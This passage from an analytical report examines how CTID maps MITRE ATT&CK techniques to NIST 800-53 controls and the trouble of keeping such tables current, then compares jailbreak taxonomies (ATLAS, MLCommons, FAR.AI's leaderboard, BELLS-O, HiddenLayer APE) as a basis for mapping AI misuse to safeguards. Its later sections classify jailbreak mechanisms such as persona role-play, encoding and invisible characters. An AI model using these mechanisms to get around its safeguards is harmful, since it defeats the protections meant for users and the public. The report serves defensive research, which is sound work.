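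The table also cannot show whether an organisation has installed a control properly. Rahman and Williams give the example of a company that monitors its desktop computers under SI-4 but not its mobile devices, where an attacker could still run malicious commands. In a separate table, MITRE (2022) maps ATT&CK to controls for keeping systems working during an attack. It describes the effects these controls could have if organisations tailor, implement and use them properly, and calls those effects "testable hypotheses" for use in penetration tests. CTID's links are also best read as things to test.

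Software built on the table can easily lose these qualifications. *SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026), a student project at the University of Ottawa, presents a tool that recommends NIST controls for a system such as a hospital's gateway for medical devices. The tool gives a control 1 point if CTID links it to the technique and 0 if not, so a control that blocks an attack gets the same point as one that may only reveal it. That point makes up 72% of the control's score before the tool adjusts for the severity of the flaw, and the rest comes from text similarity. Radaideh and Khreis report a precision of 1.0 for looking up controls in the table, but they checked the results against the same table, so no other result was possible. They intend an analyst to review the recommendations.

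### When a technique is too broad for one answer

Some techniques are too broad for a single yes or no to show whether a defender has them covered. The best evidence concerns detection products, whose makers label their detection rules with ATT&CK techniques and often advertise the resulting coverage. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined three commercial rule sets as of October 2022. One rule looks for email traffic on port 26, which one malware family uses to communicate. Its maker labels it Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), the theft of data by an unusual route. A product with this rule can claim to cover T1048 even if it would miss every other form of the technique.

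The three products covered between 48% and 55% of techniques. When Virkud and colleagues removed the rules the makers rated low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. Among the rules for 37 threats named in at least two rule sets, they also found some that detected overlapping behaviour but had different technique labels. Two products that catch the same attack can therefore get credit for different techniques, and credit for the same technique doesn't mean they catch the same attacks.

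*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found a similar problem in tests of detection products against simulated attacks. How much of the same technique the products detected varied widely between evaluations, because attackers can carry out a technique in quite different ways. The paper recommends measuring detection of particular ways of carrying out a technique instead. This would be more accurate but would bring back some of the detail that MITRE left out to keep its catalogue manageable.

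A high total can also hide uneven coverage. According to *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), ATT&CK 15.1 offers guidance on detecting 294 of 333 techniques relevant to healthcare, or 88.3%. But it lists an average of five data sources (kinds of record a defender could search for signs of the attack) for each technique used to steal data, and only 0.67 for each Reconnaissance technique.

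### Scores instead of yes or no

For cloud platforms and some other products, analysts at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) also rate how well a security feature works. Using CTID's *Scoring Rubric*, they rate each of the feature's functions (protect, detect or respond) as minimal, partial or significant. Protection and detection ratings depend on how much of the technique's behaviour the feature deals with (its coverage) and how quickly or often it runs. Detection ratings also depend on accuracy (the rates of false alarms and missed attacks). Response ratings depend on the kind of action the feature takes.

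| Rating | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Deals with little of the technique | Deals with little of it, or an uncertain amount | Gives an analyst more information |
| Partial | Deals with a medium or large part, within hours or days | Deals with a medium or large part, but slowly or with doubtful accuracy | Contains the damage, for example by disabling an account |
| Significant | Deals with a large part, within seconds or minutes | Deals with a large part, within seconds or minutes, with few errors | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware |

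These ratings are a clear improvement, because a weak feature no longer looks the same as a strong one.

The rubric leaves a lot for the assessor to decide. It does not define a low, medium or high share of a technique's behaviour, or set a number for an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also omits some combinations. For example, a feature that instantly blocks a medium share of a technique's behaviour covers too little to be rated significant, but acts faster than the definition of partial describes. Most assessors would presumably choose partial.

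When a feature gives significant protection against only a minority of a technique's sub-techniques, the assessor has to lower the rating for the whole technique, but CTID lets the assessor decide by how much. OS Credential Dumping, for example, has eight sub-techniques. A feature that reliably stopped the theft of passwords from LSASS memory but did nothing about the other seven could be rated minimal for the technique, even in an organisation where this kind of theft was the main danger. The same feature could also score differently on another platform, because the assessor ignores sub-techniques for operating systems that the platform does not support.

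CTID also advises assessors to consider leaving out a sub-technique if the feature has minimal effect on it, because a feature that works only in theory is not a practical defence. This keeps the table short, but a blank may then mean either a weak effect or no effect.

The ratings are expert opinions about one feature at a time, because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's method for products does not include testing. They do not show whether two features that each give partial protection would together stop an attack, or whether a customer has switched either of them on. AI developers may be able to use test results instead of opinions, since they can run a set of attacks against their safeguards and record the share that each one stops.

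Comparing products is also difficult. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Explorer* lists Azure's ratings under ATT&CK 8.2 and Microsoft 365's under 14.1, so a company that uses both would be comparing ratings made against two different lists of techniques.

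## Keeping the table current, by hand and by machine

MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK twice a year, but each table, including the NIST one, stays tied to the version its analysts used. This is why the Azure and Microsoft 365 ratings use different versions. A technique MITRE adds after that version has no links in the table, and a technique it rewrites keeps the links chosen for the old text.

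Changes to ATT&CK add up quickly. In *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, Bergeron (2024) counted 107 techniques added and 480 modified since version 9, then over three years old. Bergeron leads CTID's mapping team, which had just updated its table for Amazon's cloud platform from version 9 to version 16. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report in *Your ATs to Ts* that version 16.1 had only 203 techniques and 453 sub-techniques, so Bergeron's count must include sub-techniques. If it covers only the Enterprise matrix, nearly nine in ten entries were new or modified. That probably overstates the work, since the changes MITRE lists with a release can be as small as a corrected typo or web address.

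### Which changes affect the links

The most publicized changes to ATT&CK may affect the NIST table least. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the biggest changes in version 18, released in October 2025, were to its detection material. CTID's analysts work from mitigations, so they could ignore most of those changes.

In version 19, released on April 28, 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which roughly mean hiding from defences and breaking them. Defense Evasion had contained 44 of the 203 techniques in version 16.1. Moving a technique to another tactic doesn't change how it works or which control stops it, so its links to controls can stay as they are.

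Splitting Defense Evasion into two tactics changes statistics that depend on tactics. Rahman and Williams's severity score, for example, rises with the number of tactics that attackers combine with a technique. If they combine it with techniques from both halves of the old Defense Evasion, the split adds one to that number, and the score rises even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

Small edits to individual entries also make work. Some only require a new number, as when version 19 turned Hardcoded Credentials into a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials in the matrix for industrial control systems. A change in a technique's mitigations is more serious, because CTID's method depends on them. When MITRE adds a mitigation, the analysts have to look for controls that provide it. Links based on a mitigation lose their justification if MITRE removes it. The Enterprise matrix's list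 of mitigations seems stable, with 44 in both version 19 and version 20, but MITRE can still change which techniques each one applies to.

### How far behind the table is

The newest ATT&CK version that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) is known to have mapped to NIST 800-53 is 14.1. Bergeron named that version in December 2024, and CTID still listed it as the newest in April 2025. A March 2026 copy of CTID's mappings home page also lists it, but the page omits tables that CTID released during 2025, so its text was probably written before March 2026.

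Version 14 came out in autumn 2023, according to the *2023 Impact Report* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID). A table for 14.1 is therefore six major releases and about three years behind version 20. CTID may have updated the table since, but even at 16.1, the version CTID used for Amazon, it would be four major releases behind.

Between versions 16.1 and 20, the Enterprise matrix grew by 24 techniques and 26 sub-techniques. A defender who looks up one of version 20's new AI techniques in a table made for version 14.1 will find no controls, and could easily conclude that none would help.

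CTID used to keep up with new ATT&CK versions better. It mapped NIST's controls to versions 8.2, 9.0, 10.1 and 12.1, but skipped 11 and 13. Bergeron called one-off updates costly and announced a regular programme, backed by seven member organisations, that would release a new mapping every six weeks. The Amazon update had taken just under six weeks.

That schedule was ambitious but too slow. Bergeron listed seven sets of mappings to maintain. If each release updates one of them, a full round takes 42 weeks, while MITRE publishes a new version of ATT&CK about every 26 weeks. Some tables would always be out of date even if CTID met every deadline.

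The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* describes four new sets of mappings, for cloud controls, banking requirements, known exploited vulnerabilities and Intel hardware, but no update to the NIST table.

### What an analyst does in an update

CTID has built two tools to make updates less laborious. ATT&CK Sync, first released in spring 2023, lists every difference between any two versions of ATT&CK from 8.0 onwards. It also provides the list in a machine-readable format, with a sample spreadsheet that shows the changes beside existing mappings (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *ATT&CK Sync*, 2023). The Mappings Editor, a web page for creating and editing mappings, now includes ATT&CK Sync (Bergeron and Robbins, *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, 2025).

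The analyst uploads the old mappings and chooses the new ATT&CK version. The Editor flags each mapping whose technique has changed and can hide the rest. A side panel shows whether MITRE changed the technique's number, name, description or mitigations. The analyst then decides what to do about the mapping and updates its status.

OS Credential Dumping (T1003), for example, has links to 21 controls. If MITRE rewrites the description, the Editor should flag all 21. If the new text only adds an example, the analyst can keep every link after one reading. If it describes a new way of stealing passwords, the analyst has to check whether each control still helps. If there is a new mitigation, the analyst has to repeat most of the original four-step method for that technique.

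The Editor flags only links already in the table. A new technique has no links, so the analyst has to find it in the list of changes and map it from scratch. The Editor also can't flag decisions not to link a control. For example, CTID left vulnerability scanning (RA-5) out of the entry for T1003. If a later description of T1003 made scanning more relevant, the Editor would have no RA-5 link to flag.

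The blank notes column makes updating the table slower. An analyst who knew why a colleague had linked SI-4 to T1003 could check whether the reason still applied. Without a note, the analyst has to work out the reason again or trust the old link. Trusting it is much quicker, so a new version of the table can contain old judgements that nobody has rechecked.

CTID's plans for 2026 include "AI-enabled processes" to keep mappings current, but it doesn't specify which steps it would automate. Software already finds changed entries, so the useful step to automate would be judging whether a control helps. Several research groups have tried this.

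### Matching controls by the similarity of their texts

One attempt, the preprint *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration* (2026), follows the same route as CTID's analysts. It was written for South Korea's military risk management programme and starts from the idea that a control resembles a mitigation more than it resembles an attack. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

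The program compares each of 1,189 NIST controls and enhancements with ATT&CK's 44 mitigations. It keeps the mitigations whose similarity to the control is above 0.45, then looks up the techniques that MITRE lists under them. Each technique gets the score of its best-matching mitigation:

Score of a technique for a control = highest similarity between the control and any of the technique's mitigations

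The five techniques with the highest scores become the program's suggestions for that control.

This score can't separate techniques that share a best-matching mitigation. A broad mitigation may apply to dozens of techniques, all with the same score, so which five come out on top is close to arbitrary. The combined design adds a second score for the direct similarity between the control and the technique, which can break the ties. The preprint tests four designs against CTID's table:

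| Design | Controls given suggestions | Controls with at least one correct suggestion | Ordinary recall | "Restricted" recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare control with technique | 1,189 | 428 | 0.017 | 0.36 |
| Same, with a second model re-ranking the results | 1,189 | 451 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Go through mitigations | 419 | 247 | 0.010 | 0.59 |
| Combine direct comparison and mitigations | 1,189 | 880 | 0.021 | 0.74 |

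The headline result, 0.74, is the share of controls for which at least one of the program's five suggestions was right (880 of 1,189). It isn't recall, which is the share of the table's links that the program finds. The restricted version of recall is supposed to ignore controls for which the program suggests nothing, but the combined design makes suggestions for all 1,189, so restricted and ordinary recall should be equal.

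Ordinary recall is about 2%, meaning the program finds about one link in fifty, which is too few to fill in the table. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five suggestions can't cover all the links of a control that has dozens.

Even the figure of 880 is hard to explain. Most of the 1,189 entries are enhancements, which have no links of their own in CTID's table, and Rahman and Williams found only 101 controls with any links in the version 10 table. The preprint doesn't explain how the other entries could have a correct answer. Perhaps enhancements inherited the links of their parent controls, but without an explanation the figure is poor evidence that the method works.

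Going through mitigations had a higher success rate than direct comparison (59% against 36%), but it produced answers for only 419 controls. Those may have been the easy ones, so the results don't show that going through mitigations is better.

### Predicting the links of unfamiliar techniques

The student project SMSI includes a fairer test. Radaideh and Khreis set aside 94 of the 470 techniques in the table and used several language models to rank NIST's controls for each by comparing the texts. SecureBERT, a model trained on security writing, did best. Its top-ranked control was one that the table links to the technique in 45% of cases, and its top ten included at least one such control in 80%. A simple comparison of shared words scored 3% and 40%.

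SecureBERT did worse after extra training on CTID's links, with only 13% of its first choices correct. Radaideh and Khreis suspect that the table was too small to train on and that the model learned the table's quirks.

These figures are less impressive than they look because CTID's links are spread very unevenly. By Rahman and Williams's count, SI-4 is linked to 120 of the 135 techniques that have any control. A program that always answered "SI-4" would therefore be right about 89% of the time, roughly twice as often as SecureBERT. The share may differ here because Radaideh and Khreis also included sub-techniques, but it would have to fall by about half for SecureBERT to do better. A better test would measure whether a model can identify the controls that distinguish one technique from another.

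### Four methods and a vote

Hamer and colleagues were more cautious in mapping ATT&CK to 73 tasks for protecting a software supply chain, the outside code and tools that go into a program. Their work grew out of *Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils incidents.

They produced candidate links in four ways. They chained existing tables together, for example from ATT&CK to NIST 800-53, from there to NIST's framework for secure software, and from there to the tasks. They also asked a language model about every pair of technique and task, matched the tasks to ATT&CK's mitigations by hand, and read 106 reports on the three incidents to see what people had done or recommended in response.

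Together the four methods produced 4,458 different links, but they rarely produced the same ones. Their agreement was 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hamer and colleagues accepted a link only if at least three methods had found it. That left 251 links, fewer than 6% of the candidates, covering 94 of ATT&CK's 203 techniques.

Methods that make different mistakes can correct one another in a vote, so low agreement is not necessarily bad. However, two of these methods, the chain of tables and the hand matching, both depend on ATT&CK's mitigations. The hand matching uses them directly, while the chain passes through a mapping between ATT&CK and NIST 800-53, presumably CTID's, that is based on them. If MITRE has assigned a mitigation wrongly, the error can get two of the three votes it needs.

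The vote also rejected good links. In August 2026 Hamer and colleagues went back to 42 techniques that attackers had used in the three incidents but still had no accepted link. Two researchers judged 437 of the rejected candidates by hand, and the team accepted 79. This raised coverage to 136 techniques, nearly a third of which are covered only because people overruled the vote.

The language model's part is harder to judge. Hamer and colleagues compared three models with human answers on 150 pairs and chose GPT-4o-mini, which matched the humans on 82% and cost 3% as much as the others. They don't report how many of the correct answers were "no". If most were, a model could score well by answering "no" to nearly every pair. All three models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

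Automation can also fail before the table is used, when a defender has to work out which techniques an attack involved, usually from published reports. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated methods on 90 reports about the same three incidents. The best method led to only 77.1% of the correct controls, even after combining the results from several reports. A perfect table would not have supplied the missing controls. A third of the wrong labels were for techniques with similar descriptions. The tests used a small language model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

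### Scoring a machine against the table it learned from

Most of these studies treat CTID's table as the correct answer, which makes some of their results circular. The clearest example is SMSI's perfect precision at looking up links. The Korean preprint has a milder version of the problem because it used part of CTID's table to set the weights of its two scores.

Setting some techniques aside, as Radaideh and Khreis did, prevents a program from copying the answers, but the score still measures how well the program imitates CTID. For example, a program loses a point for linking T1003 to RA-5, a link that CTID's own worked example includes. Linking T1003 to SI-4 gains a point, even though SI-4 mainly detects attacks.

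Using mitigations adds another kind of circularity, because CTID built the table from MITRE's mitigations and the Korean program uses the same mitigations to predict it. Agreement between the predictions and the table can show that the program reproduces CTID's method, but any mistake in the mitigations would affect both.

Some of the Korean program's supposed errors look sensible. Its highest-scoring suggestions missing from CTID's table include links from SI-7(10), which protects the firmware a computer uses to start up, to techniques that tamper with firmware or the start-up process. The preprint suggests that such mismatches come from broad mitigations or overlapping wording. A simpler explanation is that SI-7(10) is an enhancement, and CTID doesn't map enhancements.

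The preprint also takes its techniques from ATT&CK 14.1 but checks them against a table for 10.1. Any suggestion for a technique added between those versions is therefore marked wrong, even if it is good. These newer techniques are the ones someone updating the table would want help with.

A fair test would need new answers from people who had not seen the program's suggestions or CTID's links. It would also need to measure how often those people agree, because a program can't sensibly be judged more accurate than the answers used to mark it.

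### How often people agree

CTID does not appear to have published a measure of analyst agreement for the NIST table, so readers can't tell whether its analysts agree on almost every link or disagree on about a third of them.

The closest figure comes from Hamer and colleagues' 437 candidates. The two researchers worked separately from the same descriptions and disagreed on 26, so they agreed on 94%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that chance would produce:

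Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They report a kappa of 0.85, which is very high by the usual standards. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of the pairs, since (0.94 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.85.

The researchers' agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a table by hand, but it may not carry over to CTID's table. The two researchers worked on the same project and chose among 73 tasks, all about software supply chains. NIST's catalogue has about four times as many controls, many of them much broader. But the researchers judged only pairs that at least two of the four methods had proposed, so there were few obviously wrong pairs to agree on, which should have made agreement harder.

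High agreement wouldn't prove that the links are right, because two analysts who both follow CTID's practice of judging controls by family will both include SI-4. But low agreement would be a clear warning, and it takes little work to measure. A team starting a table for AI misuse could have two people separately fill in the same few hundred cells, then rewrite the rules wherever their answers differ, before anyone fills in the rest.

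## Catalogues of jailbreak and AI attack techniques

Mapping AI misuse to security controls requires a list of attack techniques. CTID took its list from ATT&CK, so the obvious candidate for AI is ATLAS, which MITRE modeled on ATT&CK. ATLAS has little detail on jailbreaks, but several research groups and companies have classified them in more detail, each using different criteria.

### ATLAS

MITRE organises ATLAS by tactic, technique and sub-technique, and adds mitigations and case studies. In the copy distributed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, technique AML.T0001 is an attacker's search for published research on a target's weaknesses. It comes under Reconnaissance, a tactic that ATT&CK also has. As of October 2021, MITRE had imported 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics from ATT&CK, along with several techniques (MITRE, 2021).

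| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (version 5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

Techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS together rose from 112 in September 2025 to 140 in November, an increase of a quarter in about two months. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which is five times as large, added only 50 between versions 16.1 and 20. The September ATLAS figures come from MITRE's release notes. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, takes the November figures from MITRE's changelog.

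ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). That would make a crosswalk hard to keep current. CTID needed almost six weeks to update its table for Amazon's cloud platform, and an ATLAS table updated at that speed would be at least one release behind when it was published. Each monthly release should contain fewer changes than an ATT&CK release, but someone would have to check them every month.

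Version 5.0.0 introduced a field called Technique Maturity, which shows how strong the evidence for a technique is. It has three values:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

ATLAS includes techniques that are merely feasible, many of which MITRE would leave out of ATT&CK, where entries are mostly based on observed attacks. ATLAS users can filter these techniques out, so a team with limited time could map the realized ones first. But the field that marks techniques as feasible or realized doesn't show how common they are, since a single incident is enough for the highest value.

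ATLAS has a technique called LLM Jailbreak, which covers prompts that bypass the restrictions on a large language model (LLM). Role-play, encoding and slow persuasion all fall under it. MITRE added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques in version 5.0.0, but none of them divides jailbreaks into narrower types. Fourteen concern AI agents or the data and tools connected to AI services, and the other is a form of prompt injection.

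A crosswalk with LLM Jailbreak as a row would give a developer almost no useful information. Refusal training, classifiers and account bans would each get a yes because each stops some jailbreaks, but the developer couldn't see which methods each one misses. Broad ATT&CK techniques cause the same problem for detection products. The maturity field is also too broad. If attackers have used one kind of jailbreak in a real incident, the whole entry presumably counts as realized, including methods that have only worked in a laboratory.

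### How the finer taxonomies divide jailbreaks

The most formal scheme comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, classify a prompt by the mechanism that gets it past the safeguard. The harm it asks for plays no part, because the same mechanism can serve a request about weapons or one about fraud. They have four families:

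| Family | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording of the request but keeps its meaning |
| Encoding Abuse | Hides the request in an encoding, invisible characters or a rigid format |
| Overt Carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona |
| Composition & Ordering | Relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together, such as harmless text around a harmful core |

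The families divide into eight categories and then seventeen leaves, which are the narrowest classes. Each prompt must go in exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism. Maple and colleagues leave prompts that mix several mechanisms, with none clearly dominant, for a later extension. They also exclude multi-turn conversations, languages other than English, and prompt injection through third-party content.

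A single label suits a benchmark because counting one prompt under two leaves would inflate coverage and blur each leaf's success rate. To keep the labels consistent, each branching point has a written rule for the one difference between its branches, and each leaf has cues for what belongs in it and what doesn't. Maple and colleagues drafted the tree, placed attacks from a decade of literature and online collections in it, and revised it until every attack had one place. They then compared eight earlier frameworks with six requirements they had written themselves, including the single label. None of the eight met more than three, while their own framework meets all six.

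Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, start from the opposite assumption, that a jailbreak is usually a combination. Their report, for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls each component technique a primitive. Two or more primitives make a composite, and a composite with every detail filled in, such as the file format it imitates, is a variant. Only variants can be run against a model. The primitives have different roles:

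| Role | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Strengthens the attack without carrying the request, for example by setting up a persona |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the model's first reply |

These 67 primitives produce an enormous number of attacks. Suppose each attack has one core strategy, at most one transformation and any selection of augmentations. The number of combinations is then

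23 × 18 × 2²¹ ≈ 870 million

where 18 is the 17 transformations plus the option of using none. Some combinations don't make sense, and Timm and colleagues put the number of distinct valid variants at over 100 million.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, Sapienza University of Rome, 2025) also allows for combinations, but does so by giving one conversation several labels. The researchers asked 48 master's students to attack a small Italian and English model for two hours each, then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Their seven families of techniques are impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation (claiming special authority over the model), persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. "Data poisoning" here means planting false or harmful material in the conversation, whereas security specialists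 normally use the term for tampering with training data.

The students combined techniques most of the time. The 1,254 conversations that used any technique had 2,347 family labels in total, or about 1.9 each, counting automatically generated attacks as an extra family. A scheme that allowed only one label per conversation would have discarded nearly half of these labels.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) present *BELLS-O*, a benchmark for the filters that companies put around their models. They sort 13 techniques into three categories according to how someone produces the prompt: six obfuscate language and symbols, five use psychological manipulation, and two manipulate meaning and structure. They exclude prompts that a program generates by testing attempts against a particular model. They argue that a filter should block such a prompt whether or not it would have worked, and that the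 prompt is tied to the model that helped to create it. They still include the typical patterns that these programs produce.

The security company HiddenLayer's Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy classifies techniques separately from the attacker's objectives. *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) explains why by comparing APE with ATT&CK, whose tactics are goals. A defender can see a prompt technique such as role-play, and the model's answer, but has to infer what the attacker wanted, and the same role-play could serve many goals. APE therefore defines a tactic as a broad group of techniques. It lists objectives under the three traditional headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and includes content that breaks the model's rules as one objective under integrity.

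*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) groups attacks by the weakness in the model's training that they exploit. Its three main groups are mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to cover a kind of input the model can understand; competing objectives, where the model has learned to do two things that conflict; and lack of robustness. A fourth group, "mixed attacks", covers attacks that combine techniques from at least two of the others.

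### One jailbreak under seven schemes

Suppose an attacker asks a model to play a character and encodes the harmful request. This attack combines two familiar techniques, and the schemes treat it quite differently.

| Scheme | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | One | LLM Jailbreak, with no distinction between the parts |
| MLCommons | One or none | Overt Carriers or Encoding Abuse, whichever dominates; left out if neither does |
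| AI Security Leaderboard | Several | One primitive for the role-play and one for the encoding, which together form a composite |
| Sapienza taxonomy | Two | Impersonation and fiction; encoding and obfuscation |
| BELLS-O | Two, in different categories | Role-play is psychological manipulation; encoding is obfuscation |
| HiddenLayer's APE | Two or more | A technique for each part, with the objective recorded separately |
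| Domain-based taxonomy | Probably one | Mixed attacks, if the two parts exploit different weaknesses |

The MLCommons classification depends on which mechanism is "dominant". A model might refuse the encoded request by itself, refuse the role-play when the request is in plain text, and comply only when the two are combined. Neither mechanism dominates in that case, so the prompt fits no leaf. Another model might comply with the role-play alone, which would make Overt Carriers the natural choice. But Maple and colleagues also want the label to depend only on what someone can observe in the prompt, and an annotator who has only the prompt must guess which mechanism made the model comply.

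The leaderboard avoids this question but leaves a smaller one about whether the role-play is a core strategy or an augmentation. It is a core strategy if the character's story contains the request, and an augmentation if the character only sets the tone. The encoding is a transformation in both cases, so annotators who disagree about the role-play would still agree on half of the description.

The two BELLS-O labels are an extrapolation. Waibl and colleagues built their jailbreak dataset by applying one technique at a time to a plain request, so it contains no example of this composite and they didn't need a rule for labelling one.

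### Would two people choose the same label?

A crosswalk is only as reliable as its users are at finding the right row. If one analyst files an attack under role-play and another under encoding, they will look up different safeguards.

Maple and colleagues recognise this and require agreement between independent annotators, but their single-label rule could reduce it. Two people may both notice the role-play and the encoding but disagree because each can record only one, even though they would agree completely if they could record both.

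Some of the lower branches are also hard to apply. Within Perturbation, Maple and colleagues separate edits made by hand for a single prompt from edits designed for reuse across many prompts, usually with automated help. A paraphrase can look the same in either case, and an annotator will rarely know how or why it was made.

Published figures on how often people agree about technique labels are hard to find. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reports higher agreement among human raters than expected, but those raters were judging whether a model's answer was harmful rather than labelling techniques. The team also keeps secret which attacks it used within each category, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train against the test, so outsiders can't check whether they would have categorised the attacks the same way.

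The nearest substitute is a comparison of a model's labels with those of human annotators. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5, released in 2025, 91 conversations containing successful jailbreaks and asked it to name the techniques. On average, it found 22% of the technique families the annotators had recorded, or 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. For the narrower second-level techniques, it found 14% without the taxonomy and 20% with it. GPT-5 was much better at detecting attacks than at naming the methods. In a separate test with the taxonomy, it classified 78% of the same conversations as attempted jailbreaks.

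This is weak evidence that the labels are unclear. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 only for techniques that had worked and were likely to make the model comply in its next reply, while the annotators set out to record combinations. GPT-5 may have detected some of the missing techniques but left them out as ineffective. Newer models might also do better. But anyone who plans to use a model to sort incoming jailbreaks into the rows of a table should first compare its labels with those of several people.

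BELLS-O needs no annotators for its own dataset because the program that adds the encoding also records the label. The labels are therefore accurate, but it is unclear whether an analyst could assign them to a jailbreak found in a company's logs.

### Do the categories overlap?

In every scheme with more than one jailbreak category, the categories seem to overlap somewhat, even in the scheme that forbids it. In MLCommons's taxonomy, swapping letters for similar-looking characters is a Perturbation, while inserting invisible characters is Encoding Abuse. A written rule can settle which category each of these belongs in. A story in which the model plays a character is harder to classify. The persona suggests Overt Carriers, but a scenario built around a harmful request also fits Composition & Ordering.

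Giarrusso and colleagues acknowledge that the families in their taxonomy overlap. They note that hiding an instruction inside a harmless-looking structure often combines obfuscation with cognitive overload, and that one well-known method of disguising a request as text completion belongs conceptually to two families. The taxonomy places trigger phrases discovered by a program under obfuscation, but the annotators put an attack in a separate group for automatic attacks if it relied mainly on a trigger found in earlier research.

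HiddenLayer added Pretexting to APE in June 2026. Pretexting covers invented scenarios, justifications and roles that make a forbidden request look legitimate, so it overlaps with role-playing, which APE already had. Our composite could therefore get a third label if the character's job is meant to justify the request.

Overlap between techniques does less damage in a crosswalk than in a benchmark. When an ATT&CK procedure spans several techniques, the defender can look up the controls for each one. But a crosswalk must not have two rows for the same technique, because analysts may assign them different controls. The mixed-attacks group has clear boundaries, but a safeguard that stops one mixture may do nothing against another, so no single set of controls would suit the whole row.

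### Does a new attack need a new row?

ATLAS passes this test, but only because its LLM Jailbreak entry is broad enough to cover almost any new jailbreak. The leaderboard's primitives pass it more usefully. A new row is needed only for a new primitive, and the known ones can already be combined in over 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues gathered their primitives from papers, code repositories and online communities. They generally adapted the underlying idea instead of copying a published prompt, because developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely. A row for the idea can therefore stay useful after many particular prompts have been blocked.

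MLCommons has the most careful procedure for adding branches to its taxonomy. When an attack fits nowhere, the maintainers describe what is new about it, search for other attacks that work the same way, and add a branch on trial. They keep the branch only if it explains something that the existing ones don't. Existing branches keep their meaning, so nobody has to relabel old prompts. The taxonomy did not change between February and October 2026, but this is weak evidence that it is stable, because the benchmark used only twelve attacks for seventeen leaves. The benchmark can also leave out awkward combinations, which makes it easier to keep the taxonomy unchanged.

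APE has been less stable. In the June 2026 update, about a year after the first version, HiddenLayer added three techniques, removed four as separate entries and turned three others into subtypes. It also renamed several techniques and rewrote every description. According to Lu, some entries had been too broad or fitted better under another technique. Lu gives no specific reason for removing Attack Concatenation, but an entry for combined attacks would be redundant in a scheme that labels each part. The changes probably improved APE, but anyone maintaining a crosswalk built on the first version would have had to add, delete or merge ten rows and reread the rest.

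Two of the schemes leave out attacks tuned to a particular model. Timm and colleagues exclude what they call dynamic methods, which repeatedly query the target and adjust the prompt in response. BELLS-O excludes much the same methods. MITRE keeps individual software exploits out of ATT&CK for a similar reason. MLCommons, by contrast, includes prompts found by automated search. A crosswalk could have one row for the search method, without listing what each search finds. Without that row, it would omit the attacker developers have most reason to fear, one who keeps adjusting until something works.

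### Choosing the rows

The leaderboard's primitives are the best starting point. They correspond to ATT&CK's techniques, and its composites correspond to procedures. An analyst can record every primitive in a prompt without deciding which one dominates. MLCommons's written rules for boundaries and additions would suit the primitives well, but its limit of one label per attack would not, because a crosswalk has no success rates to keep separate. The team would still have to test the labels, like the crosswalk's cells, by having two people apply them to real jailbreaks, and then rewrite or merge any primitives they regularly confused.

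HiddenLayer's separation of technique from objective is also worth keeping, but some safeguards depend on the subject of the request. A classifier trained to recognise questions about biological weapons might catch an encoded question about a pathogen but miss an encoded question about fraud. A "yes" in the row for encoding would then be wrong for fraud, so the table would also have to record the subject.

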